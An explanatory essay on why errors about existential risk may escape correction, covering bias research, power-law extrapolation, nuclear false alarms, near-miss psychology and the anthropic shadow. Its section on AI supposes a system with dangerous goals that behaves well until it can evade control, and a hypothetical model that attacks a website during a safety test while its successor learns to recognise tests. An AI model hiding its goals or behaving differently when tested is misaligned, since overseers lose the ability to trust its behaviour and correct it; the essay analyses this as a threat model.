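# Reasoning errors specific to existential risk, and why they resist correction

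## Existential risk and how mistakes about ordinary risks get corrected

An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential. The usual candidates include all-out nuclear war, engineered pandemics, advanced artificial intelligence and the impact of a large asteroid. If such a threat comes true, the event is called an existential catastrophe. None has happened, so estimates of the probability of one have to rely on theory, smaller disasters and expert judgement, and they may be too low or too high. People misjudge ordinary dangers too, but they or others usually survive to discover the mistake, and the next estimate is better. A catastrophe without survivors would leave nobody to learn from it, which raises the question of whether some reasoning errors are specific to existential risk.

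### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) arrived at the concept of existential risk by sorting risks according to their scope (the size of the group in danger) and intensity (how badly each member would suffer). A loss is endurable if its victims can recover from it or find ways to live with it, and terminal if it kills or irreversibly cripples them. A lifetime prison sentence therefore counts as terminal.

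| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Many terrible events fall outside the last cell. Bostrom would class a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable on the global scale, because humanity could eventually recover. The looser term "global catastrophic risk" covers anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. In a 2008 passage quoted in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put a disaster with 10,000 deaths below that threshold and one with 10 million above it. Ten million is about one in 800 of the people now alive, so a global catastrophe can fall far short of extinction.

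Extinction and existential catastrophe are not quite the same thing either. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out that physics guarantees humanity will end some day, so only premature extinction can count as an existential catastrophe. Some existential catastrophes would also leave people alive, such as a nuclear war after which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, or a totalitarian regime that keeps control of the world for good. These cases complicate the idea that nobody would be left to learn, because survivors could see that their ancestors had misjudged the danger. Greaves notes, though, that people living shortly after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that it was permanent. If it was, survivors would learn this too late to restore what they had lost.

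### How people find out that they misjudged a danger

Commercial flying has an unusually good system for exposing mistakes. Nick Careen's briefing for the airline trade body IATA, *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, reports 38.7 million flights in 2025, with eight fatal accidents and one accident of any kind for every 759,646 flights. That is about 51 accidents, more than 40 of which killed nobody. An airline can learn that a procedure is dangerous without having an accident itself, because investigators share what they learn from other airlines' accidents. According to IATA's *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements* (2026), the fatal accident rate fell within a decade from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million. The trend is hard to judge from a single year, though. The eight fatal accidents in 2025 come to one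 per 4.8 million flights, but luck alone can easily change such a small count by two or three.

A single motorist has far less evidence about driving risk than an insurer does. Bostrom cites research in which about three quarters of drivers think themselves safer than the typical driver, and they cannot all be right if "typical" means the median. Someone can hold that belief for decades without a serious crash to contradict it. An insurer sees thousands of drivers and their claims. It also has a reason to estimate the risk accurately, since it loses money if its premiums are too low and customers if they are too high.

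When losses are rare, investors are slow to discover that a strategy is bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a survey of psychological research by a writer on AI risk, describes an investment that earns $10 with 98% probability and loses $1,000 with 2% probability. It loses $10.20 per round on average, but its owner will typically see a long run of gains first. Yudkowsky also retells the story of a trader whose strategy made close to $80 million over six years, without one bad quarter, and then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe. The correction came late and was very expensive, but other traders could learn from it without losing money themselves.

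Forecasts give quicker feedback when somebody records them and checks the results. A meteorologist who announces the chance of rain every day soon has a long list of predictions to compare with the weather. Engineers can also test the theory behind a prediction before anyone's life depends on it, by driving a car into a wall or loading a wing until it breaks. Yudkowsky reports a test of this sort from 1976, in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment would have to be for its clay foundation to fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it.

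People can also draw the wrong lesson from outcomes. Yudkowsky describes an experiment, based on a real legal case, in which 76% of people who knew only what a city had known beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. Among people who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent for taking none. Psychologists call this hindsight bias. Feedback from ordinary disasters is therefore an imperfect standard for judging existential risk, though plainly better than no feedback.

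### Probability, updating and calibration

A subjective probability is a person's degree of belief, given what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of the people involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had grounds to give the outcome some probability, given what was known at the time. By the same reasoning, a belief is an error if the evidence available at the time does not support it, whether or not it turns out to be true.

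Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change such a probability. Suppose an engineer gives a new aircraft type a 10% probability of having a serious design flaw. A flawed type would have a 60% chance of an accident in any one year, and a sound type a 5% chance. These two figures are likelihoods: they state how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true. An accident then happens in the first year, and the rule gives:

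P(flaw | accident) = (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.105 ≈ 57%

A year without an accident would have lowered the figure from 10% to about 4.5%. Now add a more complacent colleague, who starts at 1%. After one year with an accident the colleague reaches 11%. After three such years the colleague is at 95% and the engineer at more than 99%. They began with a tenfold disagreement, and three rounds of evidence have nearly removed it. Had no evidence arrived, each would still hold the number they started with. (Whether humanity's survival so far counts as a run of quiet years is a disputed question, since nobody could have observed the alternative.)

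Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If the engineer gives a 10% probability of a flaw to each of 50 aircraft types and five prove flawed, the forecasts are well calibrated. If 15 prove flawed, the engineer was too confident that the aircraft were sound. A single aircraft type could not have shown this, because a 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome.

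### A test for errors that belong to existential risk

Bostrom argued that existential risks leave no room for trial and error, but this does not imply that every mistake about them is specific to existential risk. The test below distinguishes the mistakes that are from those that aren't. It is a working rule proposed in this report and is not established in the literature.

A belief counts as an error only if it is mistaken given the evidence. The error is specific to existential risk in the strict sense if it cannot arise with a survivable risk. It is specific in the weak sense if people also make it about survivable risks, but outcomes expose it there and cannot expose it for an existential risk.

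The fair comparison for an error about extinction is the same error about a survivable disaster that is just as rare and unfamiliar. Almost any error about extinction looks special when compared with errors about car accidents, because car accidents are so common. If the error also goes uncorrected for the survivable disaster, rarity explains why it persists, and the error is not specific to existential risk.

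### General biases under the test

Yudkowsky's chapter draws on the study of heuristics and biases, meaning mental shortcuts that usually work and the systematic errors they produce. Yudkowsky concludes that thinking about existential risk is subject to the same fallacies as thinking about anything else, but adds, as a personal observation, that extinction seems to put people into a different mode of thought. All the biases with experimental support in the chapter arise with survivable risks, so none is specific to existential risk in the strict sense, though several might be in the weak sense. Bostrom advises caution here because the data on how people misjudge everyday risks are ambiguous, and even firm findings about personal risks might not carry over to existential ones.

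Availability is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In a 1978 study, people judged that accidents kill as many people as disease does, although disease kills about 16 times as many. Death statistics can correct that belief. On flood plains, people tend to treat the largest flood they remember as the largest they need to worry about. Dams and levees then stop the small floods but encourage a false sense of security, and average yearly damage goes up. Residents discover their mistake when the next great flood comes. People have no memory of a human extinction and could not learn from one afterward, so availability is a good candidate for the weak sense. The direction of the error is less clear. Yudkowsky suggests that people underestimate extinction because they have no examples of it, while Bostrom suspects that films and novels make dramatic scenarios,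 such as wars against robots, seem likelier than they are and make sudden, dull endings seem far-fetched.

To measure overconfidence, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa collected 1,000 answers to factual questions, each with a range that the respondent was 98% sure contained the truth. About 20 true values should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. In a second experiment, the researchers scored people's answers, showed them the results and explained calibration at length. The share of true values outside the ranges dropped from 34% to 19%, still far above 2%. Nobody can supply that kind of feedback on forecasts of extinction. But people can get it on other questions, and if they then also give wider ranges when they forecast extinction, overconfidence about extinction is correctable and fails even the weak test.

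Scope neglect is an easier case, and it fails the test in both senses. Researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. In another study, a 600-fold increase in the risk from drinking water raised what people would pay only fourfold. These are errors of valuation, which outcomes never expose. Someone who pays $80 to save 2,000 birds, and saves them, sees nothing to suggest that the valuation was wrong. People can find the inconsistency only by comparing answers, and they can do that just as well for extinction.

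People can likewise use logic to catch the conjunction fallacy, in which a detailed story seems more probable than a vaguer one that includes it. When Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a politically active woman named Linda, 89% of their student subjects ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". We can tell that this ranking is wrong without waiting for an outcome, because every bank teller who is active in the feminist movement is also a bank teller.

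Anchoring is hard to correct in almost any setting. People who watched a wheel of fortune stop at 15 gave a median estimate of 25% for the share of African countries in the United Nations, while those who saw it stop at 65 estimated 45%. Paying people for accuracy made no difference, and Yudkowsky reports that rewards commonly fail to remove such biases. This is evidence that anchoring isn't specific to existential risk in the weak sense, which requires that the error gets corrected elsewhere.

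One finding about the affect heuristic, the use of a general good or bad feeling as a guide to risk, comes closer to what the weak sense requires. Financial analysts judged unfamiliar stocks as if a good investment had both high returns and low risk, but for familiar stocks they recognised that higher returns go with higher risk. Familiarity evidently helps, and nobody can become familiar with an existential catastrophe. But new technologies that pose no extinction risk are also unfamiliar, so the finding does not settle whether existential risks differ in this respect from equally novel survivable ones.

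### One's own death and the end of an isolated community

A person's own death seems to have all the features that make existential risk peculiar. It happens once, and a driver who dies from overconfidence never learns of the mistake. The evidence is skewed in the same way, because only drivers who survived can reason that they have always got home safely. So this kind of selection is not, by itself, specific to existential risk.

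The difference is that other people survive an ordinary fatal accident and can learn from it. After a car crash, police examine the wreck, insurers count the claim, and other drivers who share the dead driver's belief may change it. The aviation industry could likewise learn from the accidents that killed 394 people in 2025. In Bostrom's grid, a fatal crash is terminal for one person, which leaves billions of others who could learn from it.

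The destruction of an isolated community falls between an ordinary disaster and an existential catastrophe. Suppose the people of an island believe that their only water source cannot fail. If it fails and they all die, none of them survives to revise the belief, and no neighbours were watching. For the islanders, this is equivalent to an existential catastrophe for humanity. Yet outsiders may arrive centuries later and work out what happened, much as researchers have linked the abandonment of Mayan cities to a century of reduced rain that included three droughts. That would be too late for the islanders, but another community that makes the same assumption about its own water could learn from it. Whether an error can be corrected therefore depends on who is left to learn from it. After human extinction there would be nobody, unless another intelligent species studied what happened.

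### The case that extinction is only the far end of ordinary risk

Some analysts would reject the search for specific errors altogether. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, treats extinction as the extreme tail of the same distributions that describe everyday disasters. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event's severity S exceeds some level s in a given period roughly follows a power law:

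P(S > s) = k s^(−α)

Here k is a constant, and α determines how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. Car accidents would have a high α, since hardly any involve a hundred cars. For deaths in war, Hanson cites an estimate of 0.41, which means that wars above a given death toll become only about a quarter less frequent each time the toll doubles. If this pattern holds at every scale, most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars.

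The data include no event that killed most of humanity, so Hanson has to choose how to extrapolate beyond them. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a war-like disaster that kills everybody has a roughly 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If people differ widely in their ability to survive, the chance is below 1 in 3 million. Both calculations use the same historical record, so the gap of at least 3,000-fold comes entirely from the assumption about how much people's ability to survive varies.

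Others doubt that the line extends that far. Hanson's blog post *Rah Power Laws* quotes the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who found that in ten of twelve data sets a power law was plausible only with a cut-off that makes the largest events less likely. Hanson agreed that this reduces worst-case fears. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* fits 111 types of distribution to historical deaths and reports "astronomically low" annual probabilities of extinction through war.

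On this view, such disagreements are a normal problem with extreme events. *The Long Tail of Disaster* attributes the difficulty to the events being rare and too large to imagine. Hanson gives an example unrelated to extinction: engineers may claim that a dike will fail only once a century, and track records are of little use in checking that claim.

This is a strong argument against calling an error specific merely because data are scarce, but the dike example also shows its limits. A country with a hundred such dikes should see about one failure a year, and if it sees ten, the engineers were wrong. Humanity cannot pool its case with others in that way. Waiting would not help much either. If the annual probability of extinction were 1 in 1,000, humanity would still have a 37% chance of lasting another thousand years, so by Bayes' rule surviving that long would favour the lower of Hanson's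 two figures by less than three to one. The same holds for an equally rare but survivable disaster until it happens. Once it does, the evidence favours the higher figure by at least 3,000 to one, and the survivors can revise their estimate the next day, whereas extinction would leave no one to do so.

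## Why trial and error fails, and what smaller disasters and near misses can teach

Bostrom's argument that existential risks leave no room for trial and error rests on three premises, some of them implicit:

1. Trial and error corrects a judgement only after the judgement has led to a failure.
2. Somebody has to survive the failure and still be in a position to act differently.
3. An existential catastrophe leaves no survivors, or leaves survivors who can never recover what they lost.

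So nobody can use an existential catastrophe to correct the judgement that led to it. Bostrom concludes that the reactive approach of seeing what happens, limiting the damage and learning from it cannot work for such risks. People would need a proactive approach, foreseeing new kinds of threat and paying for prevention before those threats have hurt anyone. Foresight may not be enough, though. Bostrom notes that people predicted the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, and it happened anyway.

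The third premise is true by definition and the second is hard to dispute, but the first is too strong. An engineer who finds a crack in a wing during an inspection learns that the wing is weaker than expected without any aircraft crashing. The argument therefore rules out learning from the catastrophe itself but leaves open how much people can learn from lesser events. It also covers only people who underestimate a threat. People who overestimate one may go uncorrected too, because the outcome can look the same whether precautions worked or were never needed.

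### Learning how to learn

People learn more from a long run of accidents than the cause of each one. Crash investigators find out why an aircraft came down, and over many crashes they also learn how to investigate, such as what a flight recorder should store or whether pilots report more mistakes when they do not fear punishment. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called this "deutero-learning", or learning to learn. Bateson argued that because every error is harmful, organisms form habits that solve whole classes of problems and then need fewer trials for each new problem.

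Burton argues in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk* that existential risk rules out this kind of learning too, because there is no series of catastrophes from which people could learn how to learn. The habits they need normally come from long experience of failure, and they would have to acquire them without it.

Bostrom similarly argues that our institutions, norms and security policies may not suit a threat that would kill everyone. Disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the great influenza epidemics shaped our attitudes to risk, and all of them left most of humanity alive. Liability law, for example, deters a chemical company because victims can sue after an accident, but after extinction nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case.

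Burton's claim goes too far if it means that no habit learned from other risks can help. Independent inspection and protection for whistle-blowers came out of survivable accidents, and they probably have some use against larger ones. But nobody can check, because an institution that prevents ordinary accidents but would fail to prevent extinction has the same record, until an extinction occurs, as one that would prevent both.

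Burton also sees some reason for optimism, because people can observe and survive the early stages of a process that would lead to catastrophe. Burton argues that writers on existential risk tend to neglect this process because they treat a catastrophe as a single event that either happens or does not.

### Smaller disasters as evidence about larger ones

Asteroids are probably the best case for learning from small events. In 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured some 1,500 people, mostly through broken glass. Astronomers can combine such events with telescope surveys and the craters on the Moon to estimate how often bigger objects hit Earth. This works because gravity brings asteroids of every size here by the same process, and because craters record impacts much larger than any people have witnessed.

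Estimating the harm is harder. At the same speed and density, an asteroid's energy grows with the cube of its diameter, so an object one kilometre across, 50 times as wide as the Chelyabinsk one, would carry 50³ = 125,000 times the energy. Multiplying the injuries by 125,000 would be meaningless, because an impact of that size could put enough dust into the upper atmosphere to dim the sun and ruin harvests on other continents. Small impacts do not do this even to a lesser degree, so the broken windows in Chelyabinsk cannot be used to estimate it.

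With infectious diseases, the change of mechanism has an exact location. Let R be the average number of people whom each infected person infects. If R is below 1, a single imported case leads on average to a total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

cases. That makes 2 cases when R is 0.5, 5 when it is 0.8 and 10 when it is 0.9. Health officials who have seen only such outbreaks might conclude that the disease causes small clusters and then dies out. If a mutation raises R to 1.5, the sum has no limit, and an outbreak can grow until immunity or changes in behaviour stop it. The officials' records were accurate, but all of them came from one side of a threshold.

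Officials who knew the formula would have done better, because it shows that something changes at R = 1. Small events are most useful for testing a theory of how the harm comes about, and much less useful when people only extrapolate a trend from them.

Nuclear war poses the same difficulty. Researchers learned a great deal about blast and radiation from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but very little about nuclear winter, in which smoke from many burning cities would block sunlight around the world. Bostrom judges that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, and adds that the climatic effects of a large nuclear war are poorly understood.

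The worst case can also be less likely than the curve suggests, because the largest disasters can work differently from smaller ones. As a pandemic spreads, people close borders and avoid one another, and the last remote communities are much harder to infect than the first cities. Hanson's two estimates of the chance of extinction through a war-like disaster differ so widely for a similar reason.

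A small accident sometimes reveals a new mechanism. Bostrom describes Australian researchers who tried to make a contraceptive virus for controlling mice and instead created a form of mousepox that killed all the infected animals. Even among vaccinated mice, half died. The virus does not affect people, but scientists suspect that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The accident showed, without killing anyone, that vaccines might not stop an engineered virus. The researchers quickly published the work in the open literature, which worries Bostrom because anyone who wanted to build a weapon could learn the same lesson.

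### Testing the parts of a system

Engineers can estimate how likely a reactor is to melt down without waiting for a meltdown, because pumps and valves fail often enough to provide the data. In probabilistic risk analysis, they list the chains of failures that could end in an accident, estimate the probability of each failure, and multiply the probabilities along each chain. If a dangerous fault arises once in ten years and two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 attempts, the accident should happen about once in 100,000 years.

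Analysts have applied this method to nuclear power, space systems and the disposal of chemical munitions. Hellman, writing for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, finds it surprising that they took so long to apply it to nuclear deterrence. He also explains that the method does not transfer directly, because engineers can usually treat a cooling pump as either working or broken, while a crisis between nuclear powers can have any degree of severity.

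The safeguards in such a crisis are unlikely to be independent either. Fear of an attack makes a false warning more believable to the officer who sees it, the general who hears of it and the leader who has to respond. Suppose that, in the example above, such a common cause disables both safeguards in one case out of 50. The expected interval between accidents then falls from 100,000 years to about 500. Testing each safeguard separately would never reveal this. Component tests do provide feedback on existential risk, but the links that matter most may be ones nobody can test under realistic conditions, such as a leader's decision to launch.

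### Nuclear false alarms

In November 1979, screens at the American air-defence command showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A training exercise had entered the live warning system. Officers checked satellite and radar data and found no missiles. The United States learned from the error and built a separate facility for such tests. But Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016) records that warning systems falsely reported a Soviet strike again less than a year later. The separate facility had addressed only one cause of false alarms, and this one came from a faulty computer chip.

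The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union early on 26 September 1983. A case study by Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, draws mainly on interviews with the officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. The satellite warning system reported one missile coming from the United States, then four more, and gave the warning its highest reliability grade. Readings from other satellites matched. Bad weather prevented visual confirmation, and Petrov had no radar data to support the warning. There were perhaps eight to 15 minutes for such checks.

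Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm, though he later said that he had put the odds at 50/50. Five missiles seemed far too few for a surprise attack, and the alert's high reliability grade made him more suspicious, because the system should not have been able to give that grade under those conditions. The satellite's sensors had in fact picked up reflected sunlight.

This incident can be read as a case of safeguards working. The Soviet Union had put an officer, Petrov, between the satellites and the leadership, and he caught the error. Had he confirmed the attack, his superiors, the general staff and the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov would still have stood between his report and a launch. Chatham House also says that Soviet policy was probably to launch only when under attack, not on a warning alone. Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, takes this view of close calls in general,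 crediting prudence and effective controls rather than luck. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, notes that many crises, and even wars involving nuclear-armed states, have passed without nuclear use since 1945. Gavin adds that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

But the same night can also look like luck. Petrov was on duty only because he was covering for a sick colleague. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and another officer might have trusted the screen. Some accounts suggest that the system sent its warnings to the general staff automatically, in which case Petrov was less of a barrier than he seems. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) concludes from a range of cases that individual judgement, often against protocol, prevented disaster. If so, the people who departed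 from the official safeguards deserve more credit than the safeguards do.

Some of the facts support both accounts. Twelve of the warning satellites had already failed, although the system had entered service only the year before. That record gave Petrov a reason to doubt the alarm, but it also shows why a false alarm was likely.

To decide between the two accounts, one would have to know what other officers would have done, and what the general staff would have done with a wrong report. The peaceful outcome says little about either. Suppose an optimist thinks that a serious false alarm leads to nuclear war one time in 10,000, and a pessimist thinks it does so one time in ten. With one such alarm per decade, the optimist expects a war every 100,000 years and the pessimist expects one every century. Now an alarm ends peacefully. The optimist had given that outcome a probability of 99.99% and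 the pessimist 90%, so somebody who was evenly split between the two views should move only from 50% to about 53% in the optimist's favour. After five peaceful alarms the figure is still only 63%. (This treats survival as ordinary evidence, which is itself in dispute.)

A single war would favour the pessimist by 1,000 to one, but few people might be left to learn from it. The shooting down of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was a comparable failure on a scale that left people able to respond. On 1 September 1983, less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet controllers mistook the airliner for an American reconnaissance plane. A fighter pilot reported that it had flashing lights but was ordered to fire anyway, and 269 people died. Everyone could see that the checks had failed, and the next year governments agreed to amend international aviation law to ban the use of weapons against civil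 aircraft in flight. The case makes it harder to believe that Soviet commanders could be relied on to hold fire when in doubt, though it does not show that a false missile warning would have led to a nuclear launch, which needed more approvals.

Studying each incident closely can teach us more than counting how many ended well. Bennett, in another chapter for the Applied Physics Laboratory, recommends tracing step by step how nuclear weapons were nearly used. The known cases are a biased and incomplete sample (Petrov's stayed secret until the 1990s), but Bennett argues that they can help set a lower bound on the risk. They can certainly do so for the frequency of false alarms, because undisclosed cases would only add to the total. Estimating the probability of war from that frequency still requires knowing how likely a false alarm is to lead to war, which is where the optimist and the pessimist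 disagree.

### How near misses change people's caution

Psychologists define a near miss as an event that had a real chance of ending in disaster but did not, largely because of luck. The dispute is therefore partly about whether Petrov's alarm qualifies. Experiments on ordinary hazards avoid this problem because researchers can tell participants that luck decided the outcome.

In Dillon and Tinsley's *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students and NASA staff rated the manager of a space mission. In different versions of the case, the manager's decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed, so they were counting a lucky escape as a success.

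In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that participants who had experienced a near miss with flood damage bought less flood insurance than those who had not, and some bought none. In a second scenario, a near miss made people less willing to evacuate before a possible hurricane. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters showed the same pattern as the general public. Dillon explains in Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* that people may accept that chance was involved and still come to see the good outcome as more certain.

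But the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people take more risks if they see it as a disaster that did not occur, and fewer if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". When a tree falls beside a house, the near miss is resilient if the owner thinks about the undamaged roof, and vulnerable if the owner thinks about the bedroom a metre away.

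*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) reports two later experiments on why this happens. Participants considered a hurricane threat after receiving one of three backgrounds: an earlier near miss without harm, an earlier near miss with prominent negative details, or no information about near misses. People who read about the harmless near miss were the least likely to protect themselves. They were no more willing to take risks in general than the other groups, but they felt more optimistic, which partly explained the difference in their decisions.

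Reduced caution after a lucky escape can be reasonable. An owner whose house withstands a storm has some evidence that it is sturdy, and a family that drops its insurance after a quiet year may be correcting an overreaction to the last flood. But participants in the 2011 experiments also had information that the risk was high, and a single lucky outcome gave them little reason to disregard it.

Hypothetical choices may exaggerate the effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied real evacuation decisions in South Carolina in 1996. People there had left their homes because of Hurricane Bertha, but the storm struck North Carolina instead. Dow and Cutter found no "cry wolf" effect, in which a false alarm makes people less likely to evacuate the next time. The earlier evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

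Organisations can make the same mistake with far worse results. Foam had broken off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights without causing a disaster, and NASA managers came to accept it. In 2003 a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing, and seven astronauts died. Tinsley writes that many, perhaps most, man-made disasters follow near misses that organisations could have learned from. But organisations can sometimes learn without a disaster. According to BYU News's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded near misses better and made more use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project.

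So complacency after near misses arises with many kinds of hazard and can be partly corrected before a disaster. It is specific to existential risk in the weak sense only where people would need the disaster to recognise their mistake. NASA could examine the wreckage of Columbia, but governments with nuclear weapons have had only false alarms and crises that ended without nuclear war. Both optimists and pessimists can explain those events.

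In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that such governments have become overconfident. Pelopidas examines three failures to learn from nuclear crises and uses French sources on the Cuban missile crisis to show some of the causes of overconfidence in an acute form. The paper also challenges the belief that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. If that fear is not automatic, the peaceful end of one crisis is a poor reason to expect the next to end peacefully. Pelopidas notes that the last elite witness of the Cuban crisis has died, so future leaders will know even this near miss only at second hand.

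Pelopidas wants security scholars to take luck seriously as a subject of research. That seems right, but attributing an outcome to luck requires as much evidence as attributing it to control, because both are claims about what would have happened if somebody else had been on duty or a message had arrived an hour later.

### Whether AI allows a second attempt

Writers on advanced AI disagree about whether developers will get useful feedback before a mistake becomes irreversible. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) accept that developers can experiment on systems too weak to overpower humanity. They argue that the decisive attempt comes with the first system strong enough to do so, because nobody will be able to switch it off and try again if the methods for shaping its goals fail. Success with weaker systems would offer little reassurance, since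 those systems never had a real opportunity to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but often cannot repair after launch.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that there will be a single decisive attempt. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the adoption of AI by companies and governments, which they expect to be much slower. Long before anyone trusts a system with consequential decisions, they argue, it will have to prove reliable in less important ones, and its failures there will show people what to fix. Self-driving cars are one of their examples: companies tested them for years and expanded gradually, and a poor safety record could put a company out of the business. (Narayanan and Kapoor also object to numerical estimates of AI risk, which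 is a separate argument.)

Like the outbreak example, the disagreement depends on whether there is a threshold and whether behaviour below it shows what would happen above it. If AI systems make clumsy attempts to evade control while people can still stop them, developers will get the feedback that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But a system with dangerous goals might behave well until it could succeed. It would then be about as likely as a safe system to behave well in minor tasks, so by Bayes' rule its good behaviour would give developers almost no evidence that it was safe.

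Early misbehaviour by AI systems supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that training can produce goals nobody wanted, but it also undermines the idea that the first serious failure would come without warning. Gradual deployment, however, helps only if people investigate each failure before giving the next system more access.

Even a careful investigation may not settle what a failure means. Suppose a model attacks a real website during a safety test, and its successor attacks less often but also describes the situation as a test more often. The lower attack rate could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Lessons about containment would be easier to draw, because developers could cut off internet access during tests without knowing why the first model attacked.

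## Whether our survival so far hides the true level of risk

Humanity has survived every asteroid impact, volcanic eruption and nuclear false alarm in its history. This record may make such events look rarer or less deadly than they are, because if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be here to study it. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the evidence is skewed because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Any such error could persist because humanity, unlike a driver who has always got home safely, can't check its record against statistics on others of its kind.

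### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that historical frequencies systematically understate the risk of events that could have killed all observers. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories we could not observe because they would have prevented our existence. For example, we could not find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit Earth within the last million years, because the impact would have left nobody to find it. In their view, the absence of such a crater is therefore not evidence that such asteroids are rare.

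Their main example is a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, which erupted in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the probability of such an eruption in a given period and Q the probability that humans survive it, and suppose that P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1. Now imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. In one period, 500 of them have no eruption and keep their inhabitants. The other 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which 50 have an eruption in their past. In general:

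P(eruption | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) = 0.05 / 0.55 = 1/11

The survivors see eruptions at a rate of 1/11 per period when the true rate is 1/2, an underestimate by a factor of 5.5. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier, reaching about 50-fold at Q = 0.01 and growing without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that for events certain to kill everyone, we should draw no confidence from the historical record. They use this to criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders.

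They think the bias distorts risk estimates for some hazards more than others. Astronomers can look for asteroids with telescopes and count exploding stars in other galaxies, and neither kind of evidence depends on what happened to Earth. The bias should be worst for hazards such as supervolcanoes, whose frequency researchers estimate largely from Earth's past.

### What survival says about the rate

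The calculation above is correct, but it starts from a known eruption rate and works out what survivors will see, whereas geologists have to infer the rate from what they see. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that the supposed bias disappears once we ask the geologists' question. Long survival is evidence that potentially fatal events are rare. But given that life has survived, the number of past events suggests a true rate above the observed frequency. Thomas finds that these two effects cancel, so with a long enough record the best estimate is close to the observed frequency.

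A small example shows the cancellation. People on some planet have a record of ten periods with exactly one eruption. They know that Q = 0.1, and they are undecided between an eruption rate of 1/2 and one of 1/11. Take 1,000 planets with each rate. The probability that a planet's inhabitants survive all ten periods is (1 − P + PQ)^10, and the probability that they survive with exactly one eruption is 10 × P × (1 − P)^9 × Q. On average, this gives:

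| | Rate of 1/2 | Rate of 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Planets at the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Planets with survivors after ten periods | 2.5 | 426 |
| Planets with survivors and exactly one eruption | 1 | 39 |
| Share of surviving planets with exactly one eruption | 39% | 9% |

About 40 planets have this record, and 39 of them have the low rate. If the inhabitants initially thought the two rates equally likely, they should now be 97% to 98% confident in the low one.

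Someone who looked only at the surviving planets would reach the opposite conclusion. Among these planets, 39% of those with the high rate have a record of one eruption, compared with 9% of those with the low rate, which makes the high rate seem about 81% likely.

Both comparisons are arithmetically correct, but they measure different things. The percentages show how likely survivors are to find a given record if the rate is already known. At a rate of 1/2, survivors should not be surprised to find only one eruption in ten periods, because most planets with more eruptions have lost their inhabitants. The counts show which rate a planet probably has, given that people survived on it and found one eruption, and this is what anyone estimating a risk needs to know. The percentages leave out how many planets still have inhabitants. There are 426 with the low rate and only 2.5 with the high one,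 which favours the low rate by about 168 to one. The percentages favour the high rate by a factor of 4.3, and dividing 168 by 4.3 gives about 39 to one, the ratio of the counts.

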